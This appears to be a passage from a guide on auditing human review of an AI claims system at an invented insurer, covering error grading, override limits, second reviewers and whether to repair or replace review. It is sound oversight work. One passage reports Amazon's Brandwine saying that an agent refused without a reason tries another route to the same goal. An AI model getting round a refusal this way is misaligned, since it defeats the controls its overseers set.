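To tell such a limit from suppression, the auditor asks what evidence managers had when they introduced it. A justified limit is based on a dated comparison of reviewers and the system on the same type of case, scored against independent reference answers. According to the EDPS, local managers in the Polish job-seeker scheme blocked overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, a reason unrelated to accuracy.

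Auditors can also check whether the blocked overrides were right. At the insurer, 12 of the 18 that supervisors reversed had been right, so the restriction failed even if managers had introduced it in good faith. If only two had been right, the supervisors would have removed 16 reviewer errors and restored two system errors.

The direction of the reversals also matters. Suppose 16 of the 18 reversals changed a payment back to a refusal, although only half of the sampled overrides had favoured the claimant. The restriction would then save the insurer money whether or not it improved decisions, so managers would have to show that reviewers were less accurate when they overrode refusals.

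A justified limit on overrides also lets reviewers act on new evidence. A system that is more accurate than its reviewers on average can still be wrong about a claim when the plumber phones with a fact that isn't in the file. Requiring a second opinion allows for this, but a target that holds staff to a forecast regardless of the patient's condition does not.

If reviewers cannot in practice change a refusal, the insurer may have to meet the rules for solely automated decisions, even when it has good reason to limit their power to override.

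## Grading the findings and repairing the workflow

The auditor at the invented insurer now has test scores, logs, interviews and traced overrides, and managers need to know which problems to fix first. A useful grade accounts for how badly a defect hurts each person, how many people it affects and how strong the evidence is.

### How to grade a finding

The table combines harm and numbers. Its thresholds suit a queue of 24,000 claims a month, and another organisation should set its own before it sees any results.

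| Harm to each person | Fewer than 10 people a month | 10 to 99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief inconvenience, such as a payment a few days late | Low | Low | Medium |
| A loss that money can repair, such as borrowing to fix a roof | Low | Medium | High |
| Harm that nobody can undo, such as a missed cancer treatment | High | High | High |

The auditor counts the people who get a wrong decision because of the defect, not everyone whose case it affected. At a 4% error rate, the 800 claims that skipped review contain about 32 wrong recommendations, so the auditor grades the skipped reviews as a medium finding. Supervisors' reversals restore about 186 AI errors a month and remove about 95 wrong overrides. The auditor uses 186 without subtracting the 95, because the claimants who lose out are not the ones who benefit. The counts for separate findings overlap, so adding them would count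 some people more than once.

The auditor rates the strength of the evidence separately from the severity of the finding. If the two were combined, a deadly defect reported in one interview could get the same score as a trivial one proved by logs, although the deadly defect needs an urgent test and the trivial one a routine fix. A high-severity finding with strong evidence calls for immediate repair. If the evidence for it is weak, the insurer should add a cheap temporary safeguard and test the finding promptly.

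The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, gives general rules for this rating. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through others, and evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is more reliable than evidence from the company alone. Observation covers only the time the auditor was watching. Planted errors and blind re-review therefore count for more than training records or interviews, in line with the ranking of tests in AS 2201.

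### When the sources conflict

Fourteen of the insurer's twenty reviewers have up-to-date training, yet the team catches only half of the planted errors. *AS 1105* requires an auditor who finds such an inconsistency to do the further work needed to resolve it and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit. Collecting more training certificates would not help, because under the standard more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

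The auditor might first compare trained and untrained reviewers. Suppose the trained reviewers caught 22 of their 42 planted errors (52%) and the six untrained reviewers caught 8 of 18 (44%). The margin of error on the difference is about 27 percentage points, so the auditor can't tell from this comparison whether trained reviewers catch more errors.

Two earlier results are more useful than the training records, which are accurate but show only attendance. Reviewers decided 80% of comparable claims correctly when they could not see the AI's wrong recommendation, and they had not opened the file for 22 of the 30 planted errors they missed. Most reviewers know how to decide these claims but don't look at the evidence. The auditor grades the review on its catch rate and notes that training alone has not fixed the problem.

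When two results still conflict after every practical test, the auditor should report both, state which one determined the grade and explain why. If a department's figures turn out to be false, the auditor should also recheck anything else that relied on them.

### The insurer's audit report

The report goes to managers on 1 February. The grade column also gives the strength of the evidence.

| Finding | Evidence | Cause | Grade | Remedy | Owner | Retest |
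|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept half of the AI's errors | They caught 30 of 60 planted errors; blind re-review also gave 50% | Reviewers did not open the file in 22 of 30 misses | High; strong | Show key documents beside the recommendation | Claims software manager | 31 May |
| Reviewers lack time | A claim needs ten minutes and gets six | 20 reviewers do work that needs 34 | High; strong | Fewer claims per reviewer | Head of claims | 30 June |
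| Reviewers miss errors that software could find | They missed 15 of 32 planted errors of three types | No automatic check | High; strong | Check policy dates, document lists and customer numbers | Claims software manager | 30 April |
| Supervisors restore AI errors | 12 of 18 traced reversals did so | Not yet known | High; moderate | Require a reason from the file; send disputes to a third examiner | Head of claims | 31 March |
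| Training is out of date | Six reviewers have no training on the June model; the team caught 5 of 18 burst-pipe errors | The course predates the model | High; moderate | Practice on the new model's failures | Training manager | 30 April |
| Catching every error would make a reviewer miss the target | An override takes four extra minutes | The target counts only claims | High; weak | Allow for override time; check whether reviewers override less when behind | Head of claims | 31 March |
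| Claims skip review | Matched logs show 800 a month | An automated account cleared 300; the route of the other 500 is unknown | Medium; strong | Hold expired claims; trace the 500 | Claims software manager | 28 February |
| The insurer wrongly denied large claims last year | 88 confirmed cases; about 200 estimated | Probably the defects above | Medium; strong for the 88 | Pay the 88; re-review the denials not yet checked | Complaints manager | 30 June |

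Each remedy has one owner with the power to carry it out, but the auditor retests it. A medium grade does not justify making the 88 claimants wait, since the insurer already knows it owes them money.

The retest must be large enough to detect an improvement. If the catch rate rises from 50% to 75%, a retest with 60 planted errors has about an 80% chance of showing that the rise was more than luck. The retest cannot show which remedy worked because the insurer is changing several things at once, but that is a reasonable trade-off for fixing high-graded problems quickly.

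### Matching the remedy to the cause

To give reviewers ten minutes per claim, the insurer can hire 14 more people or send fewer claims to the 20 it has. In the earlier example, the AI is wrong in 12% of the 4,800 high-risk claims and 2% of the other 19,200. At ten minutes each, the current team can review 14,400 claims a month, enough to cover every high-risk claim and half of the rest, which together contain 768 of the 960 errors. Reviewers would catch more errors than they do now if the extra time raised their catch rate on these claims above 62.5%.

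The AI's recommendations on the remaining 9,600 claims would then take effect without review. The insurer should choose these claims from the low-risk ones that the AI recommends paying in full, because an automatic refusal could harm the claimant and trigger the rules on solely automated decisions.

More time will not help reviewers who never open the file, so the screen has to change too. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns that even a display's colours can nudge people into accepting a decision hastily, and that too much information overloads them. Kasneci and Kasneci want screens that make checking easier than accepting. For a water-damage claim, the software could open the plumber's report next to the recommendation and highlight any conflict between them. The insurer still has to test the new screen. Making people answer before they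 saw the AI's advice also seemed sensible, but it did not help in the heart-sound experiment.

Software can check, without a reviewer, whether a policy has lapsed, whether a cited document is in the file and whether that document belongs to the right customer. These three types of error made up 32 of the 60 planted errors. If automatic checks caught all 32 and reviewers caught the same share of the rest as before, the overall catch rate would rise from 50% to 75%.

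Replacing the present quota for claims with a quota for overrides would make things worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct recommendations. The insurer could instead schedule hours of review and let the number of claims reviewed vary.

Withdrawing the AI system is the right remedy when people do better without it. Across all claims, the insurer's reviewers would not do better. If they decide 90% of claims correctly without the system, they would make about 2,400 wrong decisions a month, more than twice the present 1,032, and would need 4,000 hours instead of 2,400. But the insurer could withdraw the system from claims with handwritten documents if examiners working alone made fewer mistakes on those claims than the AI does. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend setting such rollback thresholds in advance.

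A system can also warrant withdrawal for reasons other than inaccuracy. The EDPS argues that human oversight cannot fully make up for a system that is scientifically unreliable or conflicts with fundamental rights, and that a human check may give such a system undeserved legitimacy.

### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each catch 50% of errors and their misses are independent. They both miss 25% of errors (0.5 × 0.5), so together they catch 75%.

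Two reviewers will catch fewer errors if they tend to miss the same ones. The insurer's reviewers caught 80% of the misread invoices but only 28% of the burst-pipe errors, so a burst-pipe error that gets past one reviewer will probably get past the next. Based on the planted-error results, two reviewers would together catch about 72% of errors even if they worked independently within each error type. In the extreme case, everyone catches the same half of the errors and a second reviewer finds no more.

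The calculation also assumes that one objection is enough to stop a claim. If the insurer required both reviewers to object, they would catch only 25%. When one objection is enough, someone has to settle the disagreements. With a false override rate of 2%, the two reviewers would disagree on about 1,380 claims a month. A third person spending ten minutes on each would need 230 hours a month, about two reviewers' monthly time.

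Two reviewers can work in parallel, without seeing each other's decisions, or in sequence. The EDPS considers sequential review well suited to administrative decisions where there is time to deliberate, and parallel review well suited to work such as medical diagnosis, where it can be more reliable. The EDPS doesn't report what share of errors either method catches.

Sequential review can save time if the first reviewer leaves good notes, but those notes may mislead the second. If each reviewer alone would catch 50% of errors, but seeing an approval cut the second reviewer's rate to 20% of the errors the first missed, the two would catch 60% between them. Either reviewer may also check less carefully because a colleague is checking too.

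The insurer could limit parallel review to the 4,800 high-risk claims, which contain 60% of the AI's errors. That would take another 800 hours a month, or about seven more reviewers, not counting the time to settle disagreements. Automatic checks would be cheaper and should come first.

### Whether to repair human review or replace it

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued in a 2026 interview with The Register that human review is not necessarily the "gold standard". According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he said people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. He compared them to emergency room nurses, who answer every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false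 ones.

Brandwine proposes "accountability end to end", meaning that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log records that it acted on a named person's behalf. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. Brandwine also reports much better results when Amazon tells an agent why it may not do something, because an agent that is refused without a reason tries another way to reach the same goal. The Next Web adds that none of these measures is foolproof.

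AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a 2026 post from Amazon's cloud business, takes a more moderate position. It warns that people approve by reflex when every action needs approval, but it would still keep a person in charge of high-consequence actions such as financial transactions. For each type of operation, the organisation would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the record stays good, the organisation can move from prior approval to later review and eventually to full autonomy, and reverse those steps if problems appear. AWS sells a product for controlling agents in this way.

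The third item in that record is essential. The insurer's reviewers accept about 96% of the AI's recommendations but miss half of its errors, so their agreement with the AI would not justify removing them.

Kasneci and Kasneci favour repairing human review. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for review by people who cannot in practice judge independently, and they would give reviewers a minimum amount of time, the primary evidence and a workable way to override the AI. A person with authority can also act on a fact that no rule anticipated. Accountability after the event identifies who was responsible, but the claimant still has to pay rent while the insurer investigates.

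In practice the two camps want similar arrangements. Kasneci and Kasneci would also automate low-risk actions, reserving independent verification for high-risk ones. Google still has people overseeing its AI-led security work, and IBM calls for human accountability at every stage, although The Next Web presents both companies, along with Microsoft, as agreeing with Amazon.

Brandwine blames reviewers' failures on repetition, while Kasneci and Kasneci blame a lack of time, evidence and authority. Neither source reports an experiment that separates these explanations. The insurer could run one by giving ten randomly chosen reviewers ten minutes per claim for six months. If their catch rate rose at first and then fell back, repetition would be the more likely cause.

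The case for replacing human review is stronger than the case for repairing it for routine coding-agent prompts, where Anthropic reports that automated checking matched or beat users' approvals. The insurer has more reason to repair its review. If the catch rate rose to 75%, false overrides stayed at 2% and supervisors stopped reversing decisions, the insurer's wrong decisions would fall from 1,032 a month to about 701, compared with 960 if it had no review.

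### What Amazon changed in its own code review

*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a March 2026 Financial Times report that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It also says that only one of the recent outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki. The sign-off rule is therefore unverified, and an auditor should not cite it as an industry precedent.

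Reports of a broader change are more consistent. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal note, obtained by CNBC, that announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, from Canadian Occupational Safety, reports that the measures covered about 335 systems. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that engineers had to have two people review their changes. NDTV also reports that one outage, with 6.3 million lost orders, followed a change that had bypassed formal approval. A second reviewer cannot prevent that kind of failure unless the software blocks unapproved changes.

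Amazon confirms that it added one human check, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, after a disruption to an AWS cost-tracking service in December 2025. It attributes the disruption to misconfigured access controls. The new check is compatible with Brandwine's argument if access requests are rare enough for colleagues to read each one.

### When to repeat the audit

An audit describes a particular model, team and workload, so a substantial change in any of them can make its results out of date. The EDPS checklist lists system updates as one such change, and AWS notes that new instructions, tools or data sources can alter an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same.

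| Trigger | Possible threshold at the insurer | What to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Any new version, or a change to its instructions or data | AI error rate; planted errors; check of training content |
| New reviewers | Five of the 20 have changed | Competency matrix; planted errors |
| Change in volume | 10% more claims, or 10% fewer review hours | Capacity check; decision times |
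| Serious incident | Irreversible harm to anyone, or 100 people affected | Root-cause analysis; look-back for similar cases |

A trigger does not have to lead to a full repeat of the audit. Under the PCAOB standard AS 2201, audit attention should increase with risk. If volume rises by 10%, the time available for each claim falls from six minutes to about five and a half, and the auditor can start by examining review time. If the catch rate has also fallen, the auditor should repeat the rest of the audit.

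The insurer should measure each change from the date of the last audit. If a queue grows by 3% a month, month-to-month comparisons will never cross a 10% threshold, but after a year the queue will be 43% longer.
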